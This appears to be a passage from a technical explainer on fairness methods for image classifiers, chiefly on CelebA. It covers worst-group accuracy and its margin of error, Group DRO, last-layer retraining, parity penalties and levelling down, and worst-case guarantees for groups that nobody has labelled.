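The most widely studied combination is hair colour and sex, which Sagawa and colleagues used in the experiment described in the first section. *ExMap* (2024) gives the counts. "Dark-haired" here means anyone without the label "Blond Hair", including people who are grey or bald.

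| Subgroup | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 71,629 (44.0%) | 8,535 | 9,767 (48.9%) |
| Dark-haired men | 66,874 (41.1%) | 8,276 | 7,535 (37.7%) |
| Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,874 | 2,480 (12.4%) |
| Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 182 | 180 (0.9%) |

*HSFM* (2026) uses two versions of the dataset with different subgroup counts. The first has equal numbers of blond and dark-haired people, which cuts the number of dark-haired women to 12,426 and raises the share of blond men to about 3%. The second has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 dark-haired men and only 100 pictures of each of the other two subgroups. Results from these versions are not directly comparable with results from the full dataset.

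### How much can 180 pictures show?

Worst-group accuracy on this task usually means accuracy on the 180 test pictures of blond men. Each picture is worth 0.56 points. If a model is right about a share p of n independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In one comparison, Sagawa and colleagues report that ordinary training gives 47.8% accuracy on blond men, or 86 of the 180 test pictures. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.478 × 0.522 / 180), or 7.3 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 55%. The model's overall accuracy of 94.9%, measured on all 19,962 test pictures, has a margin of only 0.3 points. Reducing the margin for blond men to 2 points would take about 2,400 pictures of them, and all of CelebA has only 1,749.

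Better models have a smaller margin of error, but the differences between them are often smaller too. In the same comparison, two methods that use group labels classified 150 and 160 of the 180 pictures correctly, or 83.3% and 88.9%. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error on the 5.6-point difference would be 7.1 points. Both models were tested on the same pictures, however, so a picture-by-picture comparison could be more precise. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the better model corrected ten of the other's mistakes and made no new ones, but it would remain plausible if the better model corrected 30 and made 20 new ones. Worst-group accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases.

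The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, but CelebA has many pictures of the same people. If each blond man appeared four times and a model got all four pictures of him right or all four wrong, the 180 pictures would give only as much information as 45 independent ones, and the margin of error at 47.8% would double to about 15 points. Retraining the model from a different random start adds variation that the formula leaves out.

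Wrong sex labels may be a bigger problem, because a small error rate in a large group can put many wrong pictures into a small subgroup. Wu and colleagues found 21 women labelled male in a sample of 500, or 4.2%. At that rate, about 324 of the 7,715 test pictures labelled male would show women. About 20% of the women in the test set are blond. If the mislabelled women are blond equally often, they account for about 65 of the 180 "blond men". The true number could be very different, because the audit found so few errors and did not check blond men separately. A model that relies on sex would tend to label these women blond, which would make its score on "blond men" look better than it should.

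### Why one study reports 84% and another 48%

In their NH-Fair benchmark, Tan and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training on CelebA. They predict wavy hair and compare all women with all men. Sagawa and colleagues report 47.8%, but they predict blond hair and compare the four subgroups in the table above.

The choice of groups can produce a difference this large even for a single model. Suppose a hair-colour model correctly classifies 95% of dark-haired women, 99% of dark-haired men, 85% of blond women and 45% of blond men. On CelebA's test set, its overall accuracy is 94.8%. Its accuracy is 93.0% for women and 97.7% for men, so its worst-group accuracy is 93.0% when the groups are defined by sex alone and 45% when they are defined by sex and hair colour. By sex alone, the model also appears to work better for men, although it fails most often on blond men.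 If it misclassified every blond man, its accuracy for men would still be 96.7%.

Accuracy can also be misleading for the wavy-hair label. Only about 14% of the training pictures of men have the label, so a classifier that labelled every man "not wavy" would be right about 85% of the time. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that comparing accuracy by sex hides some of the difference. Their ordinary classifier had a gap of 6.8 points in accuracy between the sexes, but it scored 81.9 for equalized odds, on a scale where 100 means no gap.

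The wavy-hair labels are also less reliable than the blond-hair labels. Wu's two annotators disagreed about wavy hair in 299 of 1,000 pictures and about blond hair in 101. Tan and colleagues' classifier matched CelebA's wavy-hair labels 86.6% of the time, more often than the two annotators agreed with each other. Some of its errors probably reflect disagreement about what counts as wavy.

Results for ordinary training vary even when the target and the subgroups stay the same. Sagawa and colleagues' lowest accuracy for blond men was 25.0%, from a model whose training they stopped early. A strong penalty on large weights gave 37.8%, standard settings gave 41.1%, and a wider search over settings gave 47.8%. A new method that reached 60% would improve on ordinary training by 12 to 35 percentage points, depending on which of these models its developers chose for comparison.

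## What happens when parity is enforced with group labels?

When every training picture has a group label, developers can build a fairness requirement into training. Researchers often judge methods that work without labels by how close their results come to those of methods that use labels. On CelebA, several methods with labels raise accuracy in the worst subgroup from under 50% to almost 90%. Methods that try to close a gap between groups have a poorer record, and many close it only on the training pictures or by making more mistakes on every group.

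### A penalty on the gap

The most direct method adds a fairness penalty to the loss. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested one for the equal opportunity gap. A smile detector that gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 would minimise

average loss + λ · (average score of smiling men − average score of smiling women)²

If smiling women score 0.9 on average and smiling men 0.7, the penalty is λ × 0.04. The developer chooses λ, and a larger value gives parity more importance relative to accuracy. The formula uses scores instead of yes-or-no answers because training makes small adjustments, which usually leave those answers unchanged. Training can shrink the penalty by raising the men's scores or lowering the women's.

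### Training for the worst subgroup

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues studied, doesn't compare groups at all. It replaces the average loss over all pictures with the average loss in whichever subgroup is doing worst:

minimise over f the maximum over g of (1/n_g) · [sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over the n_g pictures in subgroup g]

The algorithm keeps a weight for each subgroup. After each picture, it multiplies the weight of that picture's subgroup by e^(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then scales the network's update by that subgroup's weight. With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 on a picture of a blond man raises his subgroup's weight by 22% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 on a picture of a dark-haired woman raises hers by 1%. Subgroups with high losses therefore come to have the most influence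 on training.

With standard settings, training to minimise the largest subgroup loss gave 41.1% accuracy in the worst of the four hair-colour subgroups, the same as ordinary training. The network fitted every training picture, so the loss was close to zero in all four subgroups and the largest loss was as small as the average.

Group DRO began to work when Sagawa and colleagues prevented the network from fitting all of its training images. With a strong penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached 86.7% test accuracy in the worst subgroup, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training. With early stopping, the figures were 88.3% and 25.0%. A network restricted in either way must misclassify some training images, and the objective determines which ones. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training correctly classified only 40.4% of the worst subgroup's training images, compared with 93.4% for Group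 DRO.

Small subgroups still tend to lose more accuracy on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each subgroup's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the subgroup and C is a constant the developer chooses. In CelebA, this term is about seven times as large for the 1,387 blond men as for the 71,629 dark-haired women. Adding the term raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%.

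### Balanced data for the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, achieve almost the same result without any group labels on the training set. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has two steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the whole training set.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the others, and train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from every subgroup.

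This can work only if the frozen layers already contain the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds, using a training set in which 95% of the birds appeared against their usual background of land or water. The network classified 73.8% of the worst subgroup correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, which shows that it had learned to recognise the birds themselves. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did slightly better, at 95.5%.

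In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) found something similar in CelebA. Their ordinary hair-colour model classified only 26.8% of the worst subgroup correctly. They isolated the hair from about 29,000 pictures, placed it on a grey background, and retrained the last layer on 428 of the resulting images. Worst-subgroup accuracy on the remaining hair-only images was 86.3%.

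For DFR on CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced data from the validation set. Each of ten random draws contained all 182 pictures of blond men and 182 from each of the other three subgroups, 728 in total. They trained a layer on each draw and averaged the results. Worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Reusing training pictures for the second step worked less well, probably because the network had already fitted them.

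| Method | Where it uses group labels | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tuned | Validation | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Equal sampling from the four subgroups | Training and validation | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | Training | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Group DRO, tuned | Training and validation | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 88.3% | 91.3% |

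The first four rows come from Sagawa and colleagues and the last from Kirichenko and colleagues. The test set has only 180 blond men, so the difference between tuned Group DRO and DFR is about one picture.

Compared with tuned ordinary training, Group DRO classifies about 74 more blond men correctly, but its overall accuracy is two points lower, which means about 400 more mistakes on the 19,962 test pictures. The other three subgroups together therefore get roughly 470 more wrong answers. Worst-group accuracy doesn't include these extra errors, and whether the gain for blond men justifies them depends on what the classifier is for.

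### Separating body type, glasses and sex

A developer may not know in advance which attributes will matter. In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) tried to build one representation of a face from which developers could later remove whichever sensitive attribute they chose. They used the CelebA labels "Chubby", "Eyeglasses" and "Male" as sensitive attributes.

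Their encoder turns a picture x into two sets of numbers. The set b has one number for each sensitive attribute, and z describes everything else about the picture. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z, b) + α · log p(a | b)] − γ · KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) · q(b₁) · q(b₂) · q(b₃)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

KL is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. The four terms do different jobs:

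- The first rewards the model for reconstructing the picture from z and b.
- The second rewards each number in b for predicting its own attribute label in a, so that b₁ predicts "Chubby", b₂ "Eyeglasses" and b₃ "Male".
- The third penalises any statistical dependence between the numbers in b, or between them and z.
- The last keeps the representation close to a simple standard distribution.

To make a classifier fair across body types, a developer deletes b₁ or replaces it with random noise, then trains the classifier on the remaining numbers. Deleting both b₁ and b₃ extends this to combinations of body type and sex. If the attributes are perfectly separated, the remaining numbers hold no information about the deleted ones, so any classifier built on them satisfies demographic parity.

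Creager and colleagues then predicted "Heavy Makeup", a label the encoder had not seen, and compared accuracy with the demographic parity gap for three groups and twelve combinations of two attributes. No model did well for every subgroup. For men without glasses, their method was more accurate than a similar encoder trained without the sensitive labels, whatever gap they allowed. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, the method found no solution with a small gap.

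Correlations in CelebA make this hard. The second term of the objective trains b₁ to predict "Chubby" and b₃ to predict "Male", while the third term penalises any link between b₁ and b₃. But 88% of the faces labelled chubby are men's, so b₁ and b₃ would have to be linked if they predicted these labels perfectly. Creager and colleagues chose these three attributes because they are less correlated with each other than most other sets of three, so many alternatives would be harder.

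### Parity that disappears on new pictures

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested penalties on CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect five conditions with three different penalties. One evened out the average loss of men and women, one approximated equalized odds, and one approximated demographic parity. On the training images, the average gap in AUC between the sexes was at most 0.4 points with or without a penalty. On new images it was larger:

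| Training | AUC for men, test | AUC for women, test | Average gap, test | Average gap, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6% | 78.1% | 4.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Equal-loss penalty | 84.7% | 84.3% | 2.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Equalized odds penalty | 78.6% | 76.1% | 8.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Demographic parity penalty | 81.7% | 76.5% | 7.6 points | 1.1 points |

AUC is higher for men on some conditions and for women on others, so the average of the five gaps is larger than the difference between the two AUC columns.

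Two of the three penalties widened the gap on the test set, but that set has only 234 images, about 105 of which show women. The gaps hardly moved on the validation set of roughly 45,000 images, so it seems safer to conclude that the penalties had little effect than that they did harm.

The penalties also didn't measure quite what they were supposed to. Cherepanova and colleagues' approximation of equalized odds divides each group's false positives by the size of the whole group, instead of by the number of people without the condition, as the definition requires. It does the same with missed cases, which should be divided by the number of people with the condition. The second smile detector in the first section satisfies equalized odds exactly but would still get a penalty of 0.04 under this formula. None of the three formulas contains AUC, the measure used to judge the result, and Cherepanova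 and colleagues call the penalties bad proxies for it.

Mao and colleagues found a much clearer failure on CelebA, where they trained a whole network with the same equalized odds penalty to predict hair colour. The larger of the two equalized odds gaps was 0.0 points on the training pictures and 49.9 on the test pictures.

The one penalty that narrowed the X-ray gap did so most for consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. The AUC gap between the sexes fell from 8.8 points to 1.6, mostly because the AUC for men fell by 6.1 points, while the AUC for women rose by only 1.1. The differences between age groups also grew. Researchers call it fairness gerrymandering when a model becomes fairer by one attribute and less fair by another. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that this happens because similar images lie close together inside the network,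 so a change meant to help one group can flip the predictions for a cluster of people who share some other trait.

### Why a perfect fit hides the gap

Zietlow and colleagues explain these failures by splitting a group's expected error on new pictures into three parts. Noise (N) is error from labels that disagree about the same picture. Bias (B) is error that remains because the model cannot represent the right answer. Variance (V) is the extra error that comes from having learned from one particular sample of pictures. For women (w) and men (m), the gap in error is

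gap = |(N_w + B_w + V_w) − (N_m + B_m + V_m)|

When a small model is trained on a loan table, much of its error comes from noise and bias and little from variance, so its training error for each group is a good estimate of that group's noise plus bias. If developers equalize the training errors across groups, the errors on new applicants will be nearly equal too.

With a large network trained on pictures, the terms change:

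1. Each picture has a single label, so no two labels for it can disagree, and N counts as zero.
2. The network can fit almost any set of labels, so B is close to zero.
3. What remains is gap ≈ |V_w − V_m|.

The gap now depends on how well the network generalises to new pictures of women and of men, and the training set contains almost no information about that. The penalty can't reduce the gap, because once every smiling person in the training set has a score near 1, the two averages in the penalty are equal and increasing λ has no effect.

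The first step is questionable for CelebA, where duplicate faces often have contradictory labels, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If training error is zero in both groups, any gap between them on new pictures must come from the difference between training and test performance, whatever causes that difference.

This reasoning applies only to fairness measures that a perfect classifier would satisfy, such as equal opportunity and equalized odds. Zietlow and colleagues exclude demographic parity because a network can fit every label and still violate it.

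### Levelling down

A classifier that answers at random satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, and so does one that always gives the same answer. A fairness method can therefore shrink the gap between groups by making the classifier worse.

Zietlow and colleagues tested this on 13 CelebA attributes, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table shows averages over the 13. The "better" and "worse" columns refer to whichever sex had the higher or lower rate.

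| Method | Accuracy, better / worse | True positive rate, better / worse | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate network for each target** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 94.5% / 90.1% | 73.9% / 61.3% | 12.5 points |
| Equal opportunity penalty | 94.4% / 87.9% | 56.1% / 52.3% | 3.8 points |
| Extra artificial faces | 94.0% / 89.9% | 70.4% / 61.3% | 9.1 points |
| **One network for all targets** | | | |
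| Ordinary training | 93.7% / 89.5% | 72.3% / 57.1% | 15.2 points |
| Reweighted pictures | 93.4% / 89.1% | 67.4% / 59.7% | 7.7 points |
| Separate last layer for each sex | 93.0% / 88.9% | 75.6% / 66.1% | 9.6 points |

The penalty cut the gap by more than two thirds, which would look like a success if only the gap were reported. But the classifier found fewer true cases in both groups, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points in the group where it was already lower. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that the existing methods made every group worse off. Their accuracy results support this with one exception, a rise of 0.03 points for the better-off group under one method.

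The conclusion is too strong for true positive rates. Using a separate last layer for each sex raised the rate in both groups, and reweighting raised it in the group where it was lower. Both methods made more errors overall, so they detected more true cases but also produced more false alarms. That trade-off could be worthwhile in a screening test for a dangerous disease.

Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network on CelebA to recognise individual people, with a penalty for unequal losses between men and women. In an extreme case, with the strongest penalty, the accuracy gap on new people fell from 4.6 points to 1.2 because accuracy fell from 93.2% to 7.1% for men and from 88.6% to 5.9% for women.

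Philosophers and lawyers use the term "levelling down" for narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can move the Black patients whose "low risk" predictions are least certain to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary check-ups. At some point there are too many false alarms to go further, and a gap remains. The developers can still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but the system then misses more cancers among white patients and no Black patient benefits.

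Parity rules tend to lower one group's rate even when nobody intends it. They require two groups to have the same rate but don't specify what it should be, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that complies. Changing an answer reduces accuracy least where the classifier is least certain, and both groups contain such people. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that the way to equalise the rates with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Raising only the worse-off group's rate would mean changing answers the classifier is more confident about.

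One proposal is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. The smile detector from the first section finds 95% of women's smiles and 75% of men's. A parity rule would accept a detector that finds 75% of both, which is worse for women and no better for men. A minimum of 85% would require a better detector for men and give no reason to make it worse for women.

### Parity can make sex easier to read

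The penalty for demographic parity, by contrast, doesn't vanish when the network fits the training labels. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) studied a penalty that squares the difference between the average scores of all men and all women.

Lohaus and colleagues tested whether networks trained with a parity penalty still encode the sensitive attribute. They took nine CelebA attributes and used each as the target with each of the others as the sensitive attribute, which gave 72 pairs. For each pair, they trained networks with 12 strengths of penalty, froze them, and trained a simple classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from each network's last layer of features. In 71 of the 72 pairs, prediction of the sensitive attribute tended to be more accurate when the penalty was stronger, and in 62 of them the trend was statistically significant.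 With "Attractive" as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute, accuracy in predicting sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

The likely reason is that the cheapest way to equalise the rates is to apply a different standard to each sex, and for that the network has to tell the sexes apart. Lohaus and colleagues built a network that does this openly. It has two outputs, or heads, which share all the earlier layers. The head f predicts the target and the head g predicts sex, coded as s = 1 for men and 0 for women. Training minimises the average of

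ℓ(f(x), y) + (g(x) − s)²

Afterwards they combine the heads into a single score,

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ · g(x) + a₂

and answer "yes" when F is above zero. They choose a₁ and a₂ on the validation set, taking the most accurate combination whose demographic parity gap is small enough. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −0.4, a woman needs f above 0.4 for a "yes" and a man needs only f above −0.6. Both heads are weighted sums of the same features, so adding them gives another weighted sum. The result is an ordinary network with one output, and nothing in its structure shows that it applies two thresholds.

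The combined network's decisions matched those of the penalised networks about as closely as a penalised network's decisions match after retraining from a new random start. Lohaus and colleagues could therefore use it to test how decisions would change if a person appeared to be of the other sex. They replaced each person's value of g with the typical value for the other sex and recomputed the decision. For the fairest "Attractive" models, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. They argue that this is treatment by sex, which US law forbids in many settings even when the purpose is fairness. For "Smiling", where the penalty narrowed the gap only from about 15 points to 10, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

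The two-headed network is also more dependable than the penalty for reaching demographic parity. When Lohaus and colleagues required an 80% cut in the gap, the penalty failed on seven of eight targets and the two-headed network succeeded on all eight. The network needs training only once, since a₁ and a₂ can be changed afterwards. For "Attractive", going from a 50% cut to an 80% cut lowered the network's accuracy from 80.2% to 77.0%.

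The opposite strategy is to remove sex from the features, as Creager and colleagues try to do. Lohaus and colleagues did not test such methods and don't expect their findings to apply to them. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this strategy in face recognition by training a network to fool a second network that predicted sex. When they altered men's features to pass as women's, the second network's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 56.0% and the gap between the sexes shrank from 4.6 points to 1.8, but recognition became less accurate for both men and women. When they altered women's features to pass as men's, the gap grew to 8.4 points.

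They also explain why this approach can't deliver equalized odds in general. A classifier whose features hold no information about sex must predict "smiling" equally often for men and women. If women smile more often in the pictures, the classifier must make different kinds of mistakes on the two groups.

### Held-out data, fewer adjustable numbers and new faces

Because the gap may not show on images the network has fitted, Cherepanova and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to held-out X-rays. The average test gaps were 6.2, 9.1 and 5.4 points for the three penalties, all wider than the 4.7 points from ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to the network overfitting the held-out images too. The small test set makes these numbers uncertain as well, but they don't support the idea that held-out data is enough by itself.

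Mao and colleagues wrote a direct reply. They kept the penalty but let it change only the last layer, which has far fewer adjustable numbers and so less room to overfit. Their balanced dataset had 1,569 pictures from each of the four hair-colour subgroups, including every blond man in CelebA's training and validation sets. These are the equalized odds gaps on CelebA, averaged over twenty runs:

| What they trained | Training gap | Test gap |
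|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 points | 49.9 points |
| Last layer on validation data, no penalty | 30.8 points | 32.7 points |
| Last layer on balanced data, no penalty | 10.0 points | 20.7 points |
| Last layer on validation data, with penalty | 17.7 points | 15.3 points |
| Last layer on balanced data, with penalty | 3.1 points | 10.7 points |

Balanced data and the penalty each helped, and together they cut the test gap by almost four fifths, while a weighted accuracy score fell by 2.2 points. A companion experiment suggests that the method can help the people who were worst off, although a gap could also shrink this much because results got worse for everyone else. When Mao and colleagues trained for the worst subgroup instead of equalized odds, its accuracy was 39.3% when they trained the whole network and 80.3% when they retrained only the last layer on balanced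 data. Retraining other blocks of layers also worked, except for the input layer, so the last layer may not be special.

Zietlow and colleagues' own method adds generated faces to the training data to improve generalisation for the worst-off group. The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture and can also find the numbers for an existing picture. To make a new face with glasses, the method takes a real face with glasses and a few similar ones, picks a random point between their lists of numbers, and draws the face at that point. This assumes that any face drawn from between faces with glasses also has glasses. After each training step, the method checks on held-out pictures which group the classifier does worst on and generates more faces for that group.

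With men and women as the two groups, accuracy in the worse-off group rose only from 90.1% to 90.4%. Zietlow and colleagues report each model at the point in training where this accuracy peaked, so a difference that small could be luck. The equal opportunity gap widened from 12.5 points to 14.3. A developer who judged the method by this gap would reject it, although it was the only approach in the comparison that raised the worse-off group's accuracy.

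Splitting the data into four subgroups by sex and target produced larger gains. Over 32 attributes, worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the equal opportunity gap fell from 22.0 points to 12.3, while overall accuracy dropped by 1.6 points. Adding artificial faces without aiming them at the worst subgroup left its accuracy at 61.8%. Choosing which subgroup to add faces to required labels for both sex and target.

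Outside a benchmark, developers can also collect real pictures. Zietlow and colleagues recommend testing the classifier on held-out data, collecting more pictures of the group it does worst on, and repeating. Tan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark is a newer comparison of fairness penalties with ordinary training.

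## What can be guaranteed for groups that nobody has labelled?

Developers without group labels can't measure a parity gap, so they can't train a classifier to close it. They can still guarantee a minimum accuracy for every group above a certain size. This minimum is useful for large groups but often worthless for small ones, so several methods try to raise it by assuming something about where the disadvantaged people are in the data.

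### One set of answers, many possible gaps

The invented smile detector from the first section has an equal opportunity gap of 20 points between women and men, but the same predictions could have no gap between people with and without glasses. Suppose half of the same 1,000 people wear glasses. Among them, the detector might find 261 of 300 smiles and wrongly flag 14 of 200 unsmiling people. Among the others, it might find 174 of 200 smiles and wrongly flag 21 of 300 unsmiling people. Its true and false positive rates would then be 87% and 7% in both groups.

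There are 2⁹⁹⁹ − 1 ways to divide 1,000 people into two groups. One of them puts the 100 people the detector gets wrong in one group and the 900 it gets right in the other, a gap of 100 percentage points in accuracy. Every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a division like this. A developer therefore has to know which division matters and who belongs to each group, or make an assumption instead.

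In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) ran several fairness methods on US census tables while hiding more and more of the race and sex labels. When every label was hidden, the methods that depend on groups gave the same predictions as ordinary training.

### The data don't show which feature is the shortcut

An algorithm might still detect a spurious correlation by itself, by looking for a feature whose link to the target is stronger in some parts of the data, called environments, than in others. For a smile detector, one environment might be pictures from a photo agency that mostly show smiling women, and another might be pictures from an agency with a more even mix. If developers know which environment each picture comes from, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can train the classifier to use features whose link to the target is the same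 in every environment.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no algorithm can do this in general from pictures and targets alone. Their example uses pictures of digits with two cues, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the target in 75% of the pictures and colour in 85%:

| Which cues agree with the target | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only colour | 21.25% |
| Only shape | 11.25% |
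| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different histories produce exactly these shares:

- Shape is the sound cue and agrees with the target 75% of the time everywhere. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- Colour is the sound cue and agrees 85% of the time everywhere. Shape agrees 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

An algorithm trained only on the mixed data cannot distinguish these histories, so any rule it learns will be wrong for at least one of them. Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested classifiers on new pictures in which the misleading cue agreed with the target only 10% of the time. One of the methods they tested, EIIL, uses an ordinary model to infer the environments.

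| Method | Test accuracy when shape is the sound cue | Test accuracy when colour is the sound cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, with guessed environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL's success on the first dataset depends on a built-in assumption that happens to be right there, so that result alone is not enough to conclude that EIIL solves the problem.

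The general theorem shows that, in any data of this kind, for every way of dividing the features into sound and misleading ones, another division produces the same pictures and targets but counts some of the misleading features as sound. A person knows that a smile is in the mouth and not in the hair, but the training data doesn't contain this knowledge.

Extra information about each picture can help. Lin and colleagues divide the data using a set of additional variables, such as the time or place of a photograph, which must meet two requirements. Write H for the uncertainty that remains about the target. For any division based on the extra variables,

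H(target | sound features, division) = H(target | sound features)

so the division adds nothing once the sound features are known. And for every misleading feature, at least one division must make a difference:

H(target | misleading feature) − H(target | misleading feature, division) > 0

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, their method finds the sound features if both of these requirements hold and fails otherwise. A division based only on the pictures and their targets breaks the first requirement. For example, it could put all the smiling people in one group, and the group alone would then reveal the target.

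They tested the method on CelebA, with smiling as the target and an artificial correlation between smiling and sex. In the worst test environment, ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy. Their method reached 67.3% with seven other CelebA labels as extra information, including "Young", "Blond Hair" and "Chubby", and IRM reached 75.0% with the sex labels. The improvement over ordinary training is large, but it required seven labels for every training picture, and some of these, such as "Blond Hair", are highly informative about sex. Another of the seven, "High Cheekbones", may depend on the target because a smile lifts the cheeks, which would break the first requirement.

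### When guessed groups are good enough

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, give two conditions that any guessed groups must meet before a method like IRM can remove a spurious correlation:

- Falsity exposure: the groups must reveal every spurious link. If some function h of the spurious features S has the same relation to the target Y in all groups, so that P(Y | h(S), g) is the same for every group g, then h must be useless for prediction, with P(Y | h(S)) = P(Y).
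- Label balance: each target value must be equally common in every group, so that P(Y = y | g) is the same for every g.

If falsity exposure fails, the best classifier by the method's own standard still uses the hidden link. Suppose that sex predicts the target correctly in 9,000 of 10,000 pictures and age in 8,000, and that the two are independent once the target is known. An algorithm that splits the pictures by the stronger link puts the 9,000 in one group and the 1,000 exceptions in another. Sex is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, so the training method discards it. But age is right in 80% of each group (7,200 of the 9,000 and 800 of the 1,000), so the method treats it as a sound feature and the classifier keeps it.

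Chen and colleagues confirmed this with digits that had two misleading cues, a colour and a small patch. A classifier that used only the digit's shape could have reached 75% test accuracy. Training with groups guessed by EIIL reached 50.6%, the same as ordinary training, and Chen and colleagues' own method reached 62.5%. Their method sorts the pictures by the score of a reference model that should rely only on spurious features. It then divides them into groups within which the score no longer predicts the target, and weights the pictures to balance the labels.

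The method therefore needs a reference model that already uses the right shortcuts and little else. Chen and colleagues also assume that the sound and spurious features are independent once the target is known. This assumption is doubtful for smiles and sex, because a beard indicates sex and can also hide the mouth.

### A floor for every large group

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) assumes only that each group makes up at least a share α of the data. Its method trains for the worst case among all possible groups of at least that size, without trying to find the actual groups. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and, unlike Group DRO, needs no group labels.

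The simplest worst case to compute is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss of the worst-served share α:

CVaR_α = (1/(αn)) · [sum of the αn largest losses]

According to *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), Williamson and Menon proposed it as a measure of fairness in 2019. No group of at least αn people can have a higher average loss than this:

1. Take any group with n_g members, where n_g is at least αn.
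2. Its average loss is at most the average of the n_g largest losses in the data.
3. Extending the list from the αn largest losses to the n_g largest adds only losses that are no bigger, so it can't raise the average.

If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, the calculation needs only the number of mistakes. The smile detector makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 pictures. At worst, all 100 fall on the same group:

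| Size of the group | Lowest possible accuracy | Actual accuracy of one such group |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 87% (men) |
| 300 | 67% | 95% (unsmiling men) |
| 200 | 50% | 75% (smiling men) |
| 100 | 0% | |

The floor holds for any attribute, including ones that nobody has thought of, and is trivial to compute, but it is zero for a group of 100 or fewer. By the same reasoning, the lower limit of 67.5% on the true positive rate from the first section holds for any group with at least 200 smiling members.

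The floor is useless for blond men in CelebA. They make up 180 of the 19,962 test pictures, while an ordinary hair-colour model with 94.9% accuracy makes about 1,000 mistakes. Guaranteeing even 50% accuracy for a group of 180 would allow only 90 mistakes across the test set, or an overall accuracy of about 99.5%. The labels are not good enough for that, because the contradictions that Wu and colleagues found between duplicate faces mean that at least 1.1% of the blond-hair labels on those pictures are wrong.

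### Why worst-case training can return the ordinary classifier

It seems natural to train a classifier by minimising this worst case. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, argues that measures of this kind can make performance more consistent across groups even when nobody knows each person's sensitive attribute. If the loss only counts mistakes, however, nothing changes. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) gives the formula for a classifier that always returns the same answer for the same picture:

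CVaR_α = min(1, error rate / α)

Since α is fixed, the classifier with the fewest mistakes has the lowest CVaR, regardless of whom it misclassifies. Suppose one detector makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 people, spread evenly over women and men and over smiling and unsmiling people, while another makes 90, all on the 200 smiling men. For α = 20%, the first has a CVaR of 50% and the second 45%. Worst-case training therefore selects the second, even though it fails on 45% of smiling men. Group DRO would select the first, because it uses group labels to measure each group's error.

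Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove the same result for a wide family of worst-case measures, including the one Hashimoto and colleagues use. They attribute it partly to the set of possible groups, which is broad enough to include groups made up only of examples the classifier gets wrong.

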